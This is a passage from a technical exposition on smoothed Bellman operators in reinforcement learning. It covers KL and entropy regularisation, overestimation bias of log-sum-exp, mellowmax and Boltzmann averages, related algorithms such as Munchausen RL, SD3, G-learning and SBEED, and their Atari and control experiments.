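(1 − (1 − γ)β)ᵏ⁻¹ × (γ × initial loss + B)

where B is the largest possible entropy bonus at the start. The policies therefore converge to an optimal policy of the original problem at a geometric rate. With β = 1/2, γ = 0.99 and B at most 1, the loss falls below 0.1 within about 1,380 rounds.

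Nanda and Chen show that natural policy gradient, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, is a special case. Its updates multiply the previous probabilities by exponentials of the Q-values, as updates with the KL penalty do. Their geometric rate requires step sizes that grow each round, which corresponds to a shrinking λ. The method also converges with equal step sizes, but without a guaranteed geometric rate.

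They also consider averaging without an entropy term, in which case the method reaches an exactly optimal policy after a finite number of rounds. For the engine with β = 1/2, their bound on the number of rounds is 120.

The theorem does not show that averaging or smoothing speeds up learning. Its guarantee is strongest at β = 1, where the method is ordinary policy iteration, without averaging or smoothing. The analysis assumes exact Q-values, so there are no errors to average out. Nanda and Chen leave the case of estimated Q-values to future work.

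A deep network cannot easily store the sum of all its past outputs. Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020), in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding the scaled logarithm of the current policy to the reward. To see why this works, define

Q′(s, a) = q(s, a) + λ ln π_k(a | s)

The ordinary Boltzmann policy for Q′ at temperature λ is proportional to π_k exp(q/λ), which is exactly the policy that the KL penalty requires. A network can therefore learn Q′ directly, with the target

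r + λ ln π(a | s) + γ λ ln Σₐ′ exp(Q′(s′, a′)/λ)

where π is the Boltzmann policy for the target network's values. The only change from a target with log-sum-exp is the term λ ln π(a | s), and the network does not have to store any earlier policies.

Multiplying the new term by a number α between 0 and 1 splits the penalty into two parts. One is a KL penalty of strength αλ towards the previous policy, and it vanishes when the policy settles. The other is an entropy bonus of strength (1 − α)λ, which remains. With α = 0.9, λ = 0.1, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, the remaining shift is at most 1.39 instead of 13.9.

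The term also widens the gaps between actions. Once learning has settled, each difference between two Q′-values is 1/(1 − α) times the difference between the corresponding q-values. At α = 0.9, the gap for a worn engine grows tenfold, from 0.23 to 2.3. Errors from successive rounds also carry over, but independent errors partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only by a factor of 1/√(1 − α²), or about 2.3, leaving aside errors in the next state's values. The gap is therefore about four times as large relative to the noise as it would be without the term.

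On Atari games, a DQN with this modification was competitive with distributional methods, which learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just its average.

### Staying close to a fixed reference

The penalty can also refer to a policy that never changes. With a fixed reference policy π_ref, the smoothed maximum in each state and the policy that attains it are

λ ln Σₐ π_ref(a) exp(q(a)/λ)  and  π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(q(a)/λ)

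This shift is permanent because the penalty applies for as long as the agent's policy differs from the reference. A higher λ keeps the policy closer to the reference. The smoothed values lie between the reference policy's values and V∗, since the penalty is never negative and is zero when the agent follows the reference. If the reference never takes some action, the new policy never takes it either, however valuable it is.

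Mahajan and Seymour treat the entropy bonus as the special case of a uniform reference. Strictly speaking, a uniform reference gives mellowmax instead of log-sum-exp, and the two can lead to different policies if the number of actions varies between states, as in the choice between one action and four.

Mahajan and Seymour also derive targets that contain several observed rewards. Each step after the first must include its penalty. An earlier version of such targets was unbiased only if the agent had collected its data with the Boltzmann policy. Mahajan and Seymour weight each later step by the probability that the Boltzmann policy gives to the observed action, so their method works with data from any policy, even an unknown one. Their note contains derivations but no experiments.

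Continuous actions require some kind of reference distribution. An agent that can choose any real number as its action could increase its entropy without limit by spreading its choices more and more widely, and the bound λ ln n becomes infinite. Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Global Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by subtracting b/2 times the squared size of the action from the reward, with b greater than zero. Apart from a constant, the entropy bonus and this subtracted term together equal a KL penalty towards a Gaussian reference with mean zero and variance λ/b. The smoothed Bellman operator is then again a contraction with factor γ.

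Fixed references are especially common in training language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The reward may come from checking the final answer or from another model's score. Developers want the shift in this case because it limits how much training can change the model's original behaviour in pursuit of an imperfect reward.

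If the whole answer counts as a single action, there is only one step and the formulas above give the solution directly. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses learning in this one-step setting. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The optimal policy answers correctly 99.6% of the time at λ = 0.1, 60% at λ = 0.2 and 2.7% at λ = 1.

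Treating each token as an action leads to the smoothed Bellman equation. It simplifies a great deal here, because adding a token to a text has no random outcome. Without discounting, taking exponentials of both sides turns the equation into a plain average at each step, and the averages combine into

V(s) = λ ln E[ exp(R/λ) ]

where R is the total reward still to come and the average is over the ways in which the reference would complete the text. The value of a half-written answer can therefore, in principle, be estimated from the reference model's own completions, without bootstrapping. At low temperatures this takes many samples, because rare good completions dominate the average. In the example with λ = 0.1, the 1% of correct answers contribute 99.6% of it.

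*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses these regularised Q-values to study how the base model affects exploration. It assumes that the optimal regularised policy has a simple linear form, much as earlier theory assumed linear optimal Q-values. Under that earlier assumption, learning becomes easier if there is a clear gap between the value of the best action and the values of the others. The paper finds that the strength of the KL penalty plays a similar role. One way to understand this is that a gap stops small errors from changing the greedy action, while the penalty limits how far they can move the policy.

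Training methods don't have to solve the smoothed Bellman equation explicitly. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a framework for training language models to reason, considers an objective equal to the discounted reward minus a penalty at every token. The penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for the token to the reference's. The paper derives the gradient of this objective with respect to the model's parameters, so training can improve the policy directly. If the policy can take any form, the best one is still given by the smoothed Bellman equation with that reference.

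## Whether smoothing reduces overestimation

Smoothing biases the solution even when the Q-values are exact. Noise in the Q-values adds a second bias, whose size also depends on the smoothing. With both biases combined, log-sum-exp overestimates more than an ordinary maximum does. Mellowmax and the Boltzmann-weighted average overestimate less, but they can leave the values too low.

### Log-sum-exp makes the target higher

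Log-sum-exp is convex, like the maximum, so by Jensen's inequality zero-mean noise can only raise its average. For Gaussian errors ε(a) with standard deviation σ, there is a simple limit on how much. The logarithm is concave, so moving the average inside it gives an upper bound:

E[ λ ln Σₐ exp((q(a) + ε(a))/λ) ] ≤ λ ln Σₐ exp(q(a)/λ) E[exp(ε(a)/λ)]

Each average on the right equals exp(σ²/(2λ²)). Factoring it out of the sum adds λ × σ²/(2λ²), so the noise raises log-sum-exp by at most σ²/(2λ). This bound holds even if the errors are not independent.

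More smoothing makes log-sum-exp less sensitive to noise. With σ = 1, noise adds at most 0.5 at λ = 1 and at most 0.05 at λ = 10. But log-sum-exp is never below the maximum of the same numbers, so for any given set of estimates, its target is at least as high as Q-learning's. The added smoothing bias therefore outweighs the reduction in noise bias, and log-sum-exp cannot reduce overestimation in that target.

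Adding the two biases shows that the average exceeds the largest true value by at most

λ ln n + σ²/(2λ)

The first term grows with the temperature and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest at λ = σ/√(2 ln n), where it equals σ√(2 ln n). This matches the upper bound for the ordinary maximum because the earlier proof of that bound used the same exponentials, with t in place of 1/λ. For ten actions and σ = 1, the sum is smallest at λ = 0.47.

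Pan, Cai and Huang (2020), in *Softmax Deep Double Deterministic Policy Gradients*, ran an experiment that agrees with this. They compared two algorithms that each had one critic and a deterministic policy. The first was DDPG, a predecessor of TD3 in which the actor's action takes the place of the maximum. The second was a version of soft actor-critic that used log-sum-exp with a tuned temperature. On simulated robots, the log-sum-exp version overestimated more than DDPG and performed worse.

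### The trade-off in mellowmax

Mellowmax subtracts λ ln n from log-sum-exp. This removes the constant but leaves the effect of noise unchanged, so its average lies in the range

maxₐ q(a) − λ ln n ≤ E[mellowmax] ≤ maxₐ q(a) + σ²/(2λ)

The lower limit holds because noise can only raise the average, and mellowmax of the true values is at most λ ln n below their maximum.

With ten equally good actions and σ = λ = 1, the maximum is 1.54 too high on average, while mellowmax is at most 0.5 too high. If one action is far better than the rest, the maximum has almost no bias, but mellowmax is about 2.3 too low. Doubling the temperature halves the possible overestimate and doubles the possible underestimate.

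A very low temperature avoids the underestimate but removes little of the overestimation. Mellowmax is at most λ ln n below the maximum of the same estimates, so removing a bias of 1.54σ requires a temperature λ of at least 0.67σ, which is comparable to the noise.

The Boltzmann-weighted average is a compromise. For equally good actions with independent Gaussian errors, integration by parts gives its bias as

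(σ²/λ) (1 − E[Σₐ π(a)²])

where π is the Boltzmann policy for the noisy estimates. The next table compares the functions in the two extreme cases, again with σ = λ = 1.

| Function | Bias, ten equally good actions | Bias, one action far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | +1.54 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp | +2.30 to +2.80 | 0 |
| Mellowmax | 0 to +0.50 | −2.30 |
| Boltzmann-weighted average | 0 to +0.90 | 0 |

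The weighted average does well in both columns, but it can be too low in cases between them. If one action's value is 2.1λ higher than that of nine equal others, the average is 1.1λ below the maximum even without noise.

States in the same problem can fall anywhere between these extremes, as the worn and good engines do. The biases below are for independent Gaussian errors with σ = 0.5 and temperature λ = 0.5. The last column shows how much higher the estimated value of replacing a worn engine is than that of keeping it, on average, after one round of updates. The true difference is 0.23.

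| Function in the target | Bias, worn engine | Bias, good engine | Lead of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.09 |
| Log-sum-exp | +0.35 | +0.11 | 0.02 |
| Mellowmax | 0.00 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| Boltzmann-weighted average | +0.08 | −0.07 | 0.10 |

Reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve the ranking of actions. Mellowmax happens to remove the bias for the worn engine almost exactly, but it undervalues the good engine, the state that follows replacement, so the correct action loses more of its lead than with the maximum. Log-sum-exp gives the same lead as mellowmax because the two functions differ by the same constant in both states. The weighted average has a smaller bias than the maximum in the worn state, but it preserves the lead only slightly better.

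### Matching the temperature to the noise

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, argued that an operator now called mellowmax should give an unbiased estimate of the largest true value at some temperature λ. At λ = 0, mellowmax is the maximum of the estimates, and its expected value is never below the largest true value. As λ grows, it approaches the mean of the estimates, whose expected value is never above the largest true value. The expected value changes continuously in between, so it must equal the largest true value at some temperature.

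The argument shows that such a temperature exists but does not give its value, which differs between states. In the engine example with σ = 0.5, the temperature is about 0.5 for the worn engine and 0.03 for the good one.

For the Boltzmann-weighted average of two actions, Fox (2019), in *Toward Provably Unbiased Temporal-Difference Value Estimation*, found an exact formula. Let A be the better action's estimate minus the worse one's, and suppose that A is Gaussian with mean Δ and variance s². The weighted average is the better action's estimate minus A/(1 + exp(A/λ)), so it is unbiased if this last term averages zero. The term can be rewritten as

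exp(−A/2λ) · A / (2 cosh(A/2λ))

The Gaussian density of A contains the factor exp(AΔ/s²). If λ = s²/(2Δ), the two exponentials cancel. The remaining expression takes opposite values at A and −A, so it averages to zero.

The formula gives 1.08 for the worn engine and 0.24 for the good one. It also supports lowering the temperature as data accumulate, since the variance of an estimate is usually inversely proportional to the number of visits. But it requires the true gap Δ, and an agent that knew Δ would already know which action is better. Fox's algorithm estimates the gap and its variance from 20 sets of Q-values. In a small grid world, it appeared to converge faster than with half or twice the prescribed inverse temperature. However, the 20 sets started at the optimal values plus noise, which an agent could not do in practice.

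G-learning, an earlier algorithm by Fox and colleagues, uses a simpler rule. It starts with heavy smoothing towards a uniform policy and sets λ = 1/(kt) at update t, with the constant k chosen from five preliminary runs. They tested it on an eight-by-eight grid with random slips, where every step cost 1 on average and γ = 0.95. In a second version, each step's cost had a standard deviation of 2. In a third, the average cost varied between actions and the standard deviation was 4.

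In the two versions with noisy costs, Fox and colleagues found that G-learning had less bias, smaller errors and better policies during learning than Q-learning and Double Q-learning, averaged over 100 runs of 250,000 updates. However, G-learning had the advantage of a constant tuned for each problem. Even a method that always averaged over a uniform policy beat Q-learning at first, although it converges to the wrong values. Q-learning's early updates built up errors that later updates had to correct.

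They also tested G-learning on the cliff problem, with an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time. G-learning kept away from the edge during training, as SARSA does, but for a different reason. Near the edge, a good policy must rule out the step into the cliff, so it incurs a large penalty for departing from the uniform policy. Further away, acting at random does little harm. The smoothing bias was useful here because it favoured states where mistakes do little harm.

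Liang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Uncertainty-Guided Soft Updates*, choose a temperature for each state automatically. They train several Q-functions and search for the temperature at which the average of their mellowmax values equals the maximum of their average Q-values. The temperature is high when the Q-functions disagree about the best action and falls as they come to agree. The maximum of an average over finitely many Q-functions is still slightly too high, so they add a correction that increases the smoothing, for example by doubling the temperature.

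In a grid world, this reduced the early overestimation, and the policy improved faster than with Q-learning. The method also beat Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, in most of 25 Atari games with 500,000 steps each. But it also used an exploration bonus and other additions, so the overall scores do not isolate the effect of the temperature. In a separate comparison on four games without some of these additions, Liang and colleagues found that lower value estimates coincided with better performance.

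### The Atari test of 2019

Song and colleagues replaced the maximum in DQN's target with the Boltzmann-weighted average at a fixed temperature and changed nothing else. The agent still explored with an ε-greedy policy, so any difference from DQN had to come from the target.

Their theorem assumes that all actions in a state have the same true value. It states that the weighted average overestimates no more than the maximum does, and that its overestimation grows as the temperature falls. The first claim also holds when the true values differ, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it. The assumption of equal values rules out underestimation. The weights favour larger estimates, so the weighted average is at least the plain mean, which is correct on average when the true values are equal. When they differ, the weighted average can underestimate.

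The theorem also gives an upper bound on how much the weighted average can reduce the bias, but this bound can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the bound is 161, although no true value can exceed 100.

The experiments covered six Atari games with five random seeds each. For both smooth functions, Song and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0.1 and reported the best average score:

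| Game | Maximum | Boltzmann-weighted average | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 8,332 | 11,307 | 11,776 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,369 | 2,857 | 2,459 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 106,422 | 99,601 |
| Breakout | 255 | 346 | 356 |
| Asterix | 197 | 8,868 | 11,204 |
| Seaquest | 4,090 | 8,067 | 6,476 |

Both smooth functions scored higher than the maximum in every game. The weighted average also generally outperformed Double DQN with an ordinary maximum. The lack of a contraction guarantee evidently did not prevent good results.

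Reporting the best of three temperatures is itself a maximum over noisy estimates, and the plain maximum had no temperature to tune. Mellowmax's scores on Crazy Climber had a standard deviation of 19,272. If this is the spread over the five seeds, each average has a standard error of about 8,600. Picking the best of three equally good temperatures would then add about 7,300 points, most of mellowmax's lead of 8,678. Picking the best temperature cannot explain the much larger relative gains in Asterix, where DQN's gradients exploded.

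The best temperature varied widely between games. These scores are for the weighted average in Double DQN, where λ = 0 is the ordinary maximum:

| Temperature | Q*bert | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,069 | 3,477 | 272 |
| 0.2 | 11,049 | 10,266 | 2,701 |
| 0.1 | 11,191 | 6,588 | 6,254 |
| 0 | 10,578 | 5,524 | 5,695 |

A temperature of 1 worked best in Q*bert but very badly in Seaquest. Song and colleagues also tried lowering the temperature on a logarithmic schedule, but this produced no better policy than a constant temperature. This may be because a schedule that depends only on time cannot correct for differences between states, but the experiment does not establish that.

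It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from reduced overestimation. The smooth versions had lower Q-values than DQN, which Song and colleagues took as confirmation that smoothing reduces overestimation, but lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate. A more direct test is to compare Q-values with the rewards the agent later collects, as van Hasselt and colleagues did for Double DQN. The smooth targets also gave smaller and less variable gradients, which could have helped learning in other ways.

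### Smoothing in continuous control

Pan and colleagues showed that the Boltzmann-weighted average can lower the values in one algorithm and raise them in another. They used it in two methods for continuous actions, SD2 and SD3. Averaging over all possible actions would be impractical, so both methods sample actions close to the actor's choice and weight them by their estimated values.

SD2 uses this average in DDPG's target. If the actor's action is a local maximum of the critic, nearby actions have lower values, so averaging over them lowers the target. SD2 overestimated less than DDPG and learned faster.

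SD3 builds on TD3, which tends to underestimate because it takes the smaller of two critics' values. SD3 also takes the smaller value for each sampled action, but then forms a weighted average across the actions. The actor's action is the best one according to its own critic, but the smaller of the two values may be higher for nearby actions, and the average gives those actions more weight. Pan and colleagues prove that SD3's estimates are at least as high as TD3's, and in their experiments SD3 had the smaller absolute bias.

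SD3 also outperformed TD3 and, on most tasks, soft actor-critic. A plain average over the same sampled actions did much worse, so the weights mattered. But bias may not fully explain the results. In a toy problem with a car on a line, DDPG often got stuck with a policy that always moved left, even after passing the best position, while SD2 learned to stop at that position. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a smoother training objective for the actor, with fewer flat regions.

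### Why soft actor-critic still needs two critics

Soft actor-critic has an entropy term that rewards randomness in the policy, but it still benefits from taking the minimum of two critics. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, reports that one critic was enough to learn hard tasks, including the control of a simulated humanoid, but that taking the minimum of two made training significantly faster. *ADDQ* later compared the options in soft actor-critic agents that learn whole distributions of future rewards, and found that a single critic and a double estimator both performed far worse than the minimum.

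The entropy term does not remedy overestimation. The target contains the critic's average value over the policy's actions, plus λ times the policy's entropy. A more random policy lowers the average, which by itself would reduce overestimation. But if the policy is the Boltzmann policy for that critic, the two terms add up to log-sum-exp, which is never lower than the maximum, so the entropy bonus offsets at least the whole reduction. The policy is also learned from the critic's erroneous values, so it still gives overvalued actions higher probability, though less sharply than a greedy policy would.

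Taking the minimum of two critics may be necessary only for continuous actions, where training the actor can exploit the critic's errors across an infinite set of actions. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) uses the minimum of two critics for continuous actions but their mean for discrete ones. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) tested a discrete version that keeps the entropy bonus in the actor's objective but not in the critic's target. It did well with either one critic or the minimum of two. Without the bonus, the target is an average over the policy's actions, which cannot exceed the maximum, so there is less overestimation for a second critic to correct.

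### From the maximum to the policy's average

G-learning starts with a soft update and ends with the maximum. Omura and colleagues move in the opposite direction, from a target close to the maximum to an average over the current policy's actions. In continuous control they cannot compute the maximum directly, so they train the critic with an expectile loss, which weights a squared error by τ if the target is above the current estimate and by 1 − τ if it is below. With two equally likely targets of 0 and 1, the estimate that minimizes this loss is τ. At τ = 0.5 the critic learns the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 its estimate approaches the largest target.

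The method lowers τ steadily from about 0.9 to 0.5 during training. On ten simulated walking, running and hopping tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, it raised TD3's average from 493 to 740 and soft actor-critic's from 658 to 746. XQL, which learns log-sum-exp values directly, scored 564.

The next table shows how much the gradual transition contributed to the soft actor-critic result:

| τ, or its starting value | Score with τ fixed | Score with τ falling to 0.5 |
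|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 731 | 720 |
| 0.8 | 683 | 742 |
| 0.9 | 588 | 746 |
| 0.95 | 365 | 736 |

A well-chosen fixed τ did almost as well as the best schedule for lowering it. The main benefit of lowering τ was that its starting value hardly mattered, whereas fixing it at 0.95 roughly halved the score. Omura and colleagues also measured the bias and found that it increased with τ. With the falling schedule, the bias ended at about the same level as in ordinary soft actor-critic.

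The opposite schedules make sense because the two methods average over different policies. G-learning smooths towards a uniform policy, which is safe early on but would give the wrong values at the end. Omura and colleagues average over a policy that improves during training, so giving up the maximum loses little by the end. Their networks also remain noisy, and a maximum would keep turning that noise into bias, whereas the noise in G-learning's tables fades.

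The expectile loss treats a high target the same way whether it came from a better action or a lucky transition, so in a random environment lucky transitions can also make the critic overestimate values. Omura and colleagues still report good results, even in very random environments.

### Planning with fewer samples

A planning algorithm with a simulator can draw new samples whenever it needs them, which allows a different use of smoothness. Grill and colleagues' SmoothCruiser algorithm, described earlier, replaces log-sum-exp with its tangent at a rough estimate of the action values, and then needs a new simulation for only one sampled action.

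This resembles a double estimator because it uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. The tangent to a convex function never lies above the function, so, ignoring errors in the next state's value, the result may be too low on average but not too high.

The tangent's error is quadratic in the error of the rough estimates, so the rough estimates only need to be accurate to about √ε, which takes about 1/ε samples per action. Each of those samples requires the value of its next state to within √ε, which takes about 1/√ε further samples, and so on. The exponents 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to 2, so one estimate takes about 1/ε² simulator calls. That estimate is noisy because it relies on a single sampled action, and averaging out the noise takes about 1/ε² repetitions, so the algorithm needs about 1/ε⁴ calls in total.

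*Second-Order Smooth Planning with Optimal-Transport Bellman Smoothing* (Dam, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed to about 1/ε³ by adding the next term of the approximation. The remaining error is then cubic in the error of the rough estimates, so they only need to be accurate to ε^(1/3). The exponents become 2/3, 2/9, 2/27, …, which add up to 1 instead of 2.

The additional term contains a variance, and estimating it by squaring a noisy number would add the variance of the noise, the same effect that makes log-sum-exp of noisy values too high. Dam avoids this by multiplying two independent estimates. The method can also account for similarity between actions. If it ignores similarity, the smooth function is ordinary log-sum-exp and the faster rate still applies. Dam describes a 2025 method by Meunier and colleagues as complementary because it keeps log-sum-exp and instead removes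 bias from the sampling.

These rates apply to the smoothed value at a fixed temperature. To approximate the original value to within ε in every problem, λ must be at most about ε(1 − γ)/ln n. SmoothCruiser uses the tangent only when the allowed error is below (1 − √γ)λ/n, and with λ this small, the allowed error is never below that threshold. The algorithm then has to estimate every action value to full accuracy, as it would with the ordinary maximum. Dam likewise states the faster rate only for the smoothed problem and treats recovering the original value as a trade-off between bias and the work required.

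## Solving the smoothed equation by gradient descent

Smoothing alone cannot make Q-learning with function approximation converge. With a single action, log-sum-exp is λ ln exp(q/λ), which equals q. The two-state example in which each refit multiplies the parameter w by 6γ/5 has one action per state, so it diverges in the same way at every temperature.

Gradient descent on a loss behaves differently. The states in that example have values w and 2w, and both targets are 2γw. At γ = 0.9, the sum of the squared Bellman residuals is

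(w − 1.8w)² + (2w − 1.8w)² = 0.68w²

Small enough gradient steps on this loss take w to 0, the correct solution. A refit holds the targets fixed, whereas the gradient of the loss also includes the effect of w on the targets.

Leemon Baird proposed this approach, called Bellman residual minimisation, in 1995. Dai and colleagues extended it in 2018 to finding an optimal policy with neural networks. Their algorithm, SBEED (Smoothed Bellman Error Embedding), depends on smoothing.

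### The kink and the second sample

For state values, the squared residual to minimise is

E[ ( maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] − V(s) )² ]

where the outer average is over the states in the data. The maximum puts kinks in this loss wherever two actions tie, and the gradient jumps there.

The average over next states causes a separate difficulty, even for a fixed policy with no maximum. A single observed transition gives the error r + γV(s′) − V(s), which equals the residual on average. But the average of its square is too large:

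average squared error = residual² + γ² Var(V(s′))

For example, when a good engine is kept, the next state is worth 5.34 or 4.31 with equal probability. The residual is zero at the correct values, but the sampled error is +0.47 or −0.47, so its square averages 0.22. An algorithm that minimises the sampled squared error can reduce this excess by moving the two state values closer together. If the policy is fixed at the optimal one and the data contain equal numbers of good and worn engines, the minimum is at 4.89 for a good engine and 4.02 for a worn one, instead of 5.34 and 4.31, and more data does not correct this.

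Sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, because the product of their errors equals the squared residual on average. A simulator can supply both samples, but recorded experience almost never does, a difficulty known as the double-sample problem. Q-learning avoids it by treating the target as fixed, so its update needs only the average error. The problem also disappears in a deterministic environment, where the variance is zero.

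### A condition that holds for every action

Log-sum-exp removes the kinks, and it also allows a reformulation with no maximum or sum over actions. Write q(s, a) for r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where the average is over next states. At the smoothed solution, V(s) is the log-sum-exp of these values, so the Boltzmann policy is

π(a | s) = exp( (q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ )

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the consistency condition:

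V(s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − λ log π(a | s)

For every action, good or bad, the action's value plus −λ log π equals the state's value. For a worn engine at λ = 0.5, the smoothed policy replaces the engine 53% of the time. The sum is 5.503 + 0.314 for replacing and 5.435 + 0.382 for keeping, and both equal 5.817. A less valuable action has a lower probability, so its −λ log π term is larger by exactly the difference in value.

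Conversely, if some V and π satisfy the condition for every state and action, then π must have the exponential form above. Its probabilities sum to 1, so V(s) must equal the log-sum-exp of the q-values. V is therefore a fixed point of the smoothed Bellman operator, which has only one because it is a contraction. Solving the smoothed equation amounts to finding a value function and a policy that satisfy the condition everywhere.

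Because the condition concerns one action at a time, the data can come from any policy that tries all the actions. With continuous actions, it also avoids an integral over the whole action set. It extends to k steps without any correction for how the agent chose its actions:

V(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) + γᵏ V(sₖ) ]

where t runs from 0 to k − 1 and the actions can be any fixed sequence. Dai and colleagues note that other researchers had found the same condition before them, by different routes.

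### Removing the variance

The natural loss is now the average squared gap between the two sides of the condition. It has no kinks, but it still contains the square of an average over next states. SBEED gets around this with the identity

x² = max over ν of (2νx − ν²)

Here x is the residual of the consistency condition for one state and action. The bracket equals x² − (x − ν)², so it is largest at ν = x. The left side squares x, but the right side only multiplies x by ν, so one sampled next state is enough for an unbiased estimate.

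There is a separate ν for each state and action, which a second network can represent. Let δ = r + γV(s′) − λ log π(a | s) be the sampled right-hand side of the condition, and substitute ν = ρ(s, a) − V(s). The problem becomes

minimise over V and π, maximise over ρ: E[(δ − V(s))²] − E[(δ − ρ(s, a))²]

The first term is the sampled squared error, including the unwanted variance. Maximising the whole expression over ρ means minimising the second average. This is ordinary regression, so the best ρ(s, a) is the average of δ for that state and action. The second term then equals the variance of δ around its average, γ² Var(V(s′)), which is exactly the excess in the first term. With the earlier values, this variance is 0.22 for keeping a good engine.

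SBEED multiplies the second term by a constant η between 0 and 1. At η = 1, this term removes all the variance. At η = 0, the auxiliary function disappears and the objective becomes that of path consistency learning, an algorithm that *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced. Path consistency learning minimises the squared consistency error over sequences of several steps, using both fresh experience and a replay buffer. In a random environment, it has the same bias as the engine example. Dai and colleagues expect the bias to matter most when some actions have much more variable outcomes than others.

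Setting η below 1 can still make sense because the auxiliary network only approximates the average of δ, so subtracting its error adds a bias of its own.

SBEED repeats four steps:

1. Collect transitions with the current policy and add them to a replay buffer.
2. Fit ρ to the sampled values of δ by regression.
3. Hold ρ fixed and take a gradient step that lowers the loss with respect to V and π. Alternate this with step 2 many times, with step sizes that shrink.
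4. Use the new policy to collect the next transitions.

With η = 1, the policy update in step 3 raises the log-probability of an action in proportion to ρ(s, a) − V(s), so actions that look better than the state's current value become more likely. In the experiments, this step also penalised the KL divergence from the previous policy.

### What the theory proves

Dai and colleagues analysed SBEED with η = 1 on a fixed dataset, recorded along one long run of a policy that gives every action nonzero probability. They assumed that the algorithm fits ρ exactly before each step, that the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate, and that the noise in the gradient has bounded variance. Under these assumptions, the expected squared size of the gradient at a randomly chosen step falls as 1/√N over N steps. The algorithm therefore approaches a stationary point of the loss on that dataset, meaning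 a point where the gradient is zero. When ρ is a neural network that cannot be fitted exactly, a variant with separate step sizes for ρ and for the other two networks converges to a point where all the gradients are zero.

This improved on Q-learning, which has no comparable guarantee for nonlinear approximators. However, a stationary point can be a poor local minimum or a saddle point. The proof also does not cover the full training loop, in which the data change with the policy.

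A second theorem bounds the squared distance between the learned values and V∗ by the sum of four errors:

- approximation error, because the networks may be unable to represent the smoothed solution
- smoothing error, of order λ²
- sampling error, of order 1/√T for T recorded steps, apart from logarithmic factors
- optimisation error, the distance between the values found and the best ones for the dataset.

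The last term in the bound is unknown, and the convergence theorem does not show that it is small. The two theorems together therefore do not show that SBEED finds a near-optimal solution.

The λ² rate also treats C, the largest size of log π under the smoothed optimal policy, as a constant, although C can grow as λ shrinks. By the consistency condition, λ log π(a | s) equals q(s, a) − V(s), so λC is at least as large as the biggest gap between action values in any state. The bound contains the term 16λ²C², which therefore does not vanish as λ goes to zero unless the gaps do. For the engine, which has a gap of 1.03 in the good state, this term stays above about 17. The actual smoothing bias does vanish, because it is at most λ ln n/(1 − γ), so the theorem's bound is loose when λ is small.

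The distance in the theorem is based on the average square of γE[e(s′)] − e(s), where e(s) is the error in the value of s, rather than on the ordinary distance between values. If every value is too high by 10 and γ = 0.99, this average is only 0.1², or 0.01.

### The experiments of 2018

Dai and colleagues compared SBEED with DDPG, which learns from a replay buffer, and with TRPO and Dual-AC, which use only fresh data. They tested the algorithms on five simulated control tasks: Pendulum, InvertedDoublePendulum, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. SBEED collected the most reward on all five. When it also used only fresh data, it matched or outperformed TRPO and Dual-AC.

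These results are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison included neither TD3 nor soft actor-critic, which both appeared in 2018. Each algorithm ran with five random seeds, and the plots showed 50% confidence intervals. At that sample size, 95% intervals would be almost four times as wide.

The theory takes η = 1, but the experiments tuned η only between 0.004 and 0.1, so the tuned algorithm removed at most a tenth of the variance term. In the engine example with the fixed policy, η = 0.1 would raise the estimate for a good engine only from 4.89 to 4.92, while the correct value is 5.34. Deterministic simulations have no variance to remove, so success on them is little evidence of whether the auxiliary function works.

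A separate test on Swimmer, with random transitions added, is more informative. Intermediate values of the temperature, η, and the number of steps in the consistency condition worked best. Partial correction for variance therefore worked better than full correction or none. These results come from one task, so they do not show how to choose the settings for others.

### A small residual can hide a large error

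Even a perfect minimiser would be of limited use if a small residual did not mean accurate values. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, raised this objection for the simpler problem of estimating the value of a fixed policy. If e is the error in the Q-values, the residual is

e(s, a) − γ E[e(s′, a′)]

Errors with the same sign largely cancel in the residual. If every value is too high by 1 and γ = 0.99, every residual is 0.01. If the errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, a typical residual is about 1, although the values are no less accurate. Accumulated overestimation largely cancels because its errors share a sign. At this discount factor, an excess of 0.1 in every maximum produces a uniform bias of 9.9 but a residual of only 0.099.

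Missing data cause a worse failure. Suppose that no state gives any reward, so all true values are 0, and the data contain only the transition from state s₀ to state s₁. With γ = 0.99, setting the value of s₀ to 99 and that of s₁ to 100 makes the residual in the data zero, as does any multiple of these values, because the data do not determine the value of s₁. Smoothing does not help, because the consistency condition also leaves that value undetermined.

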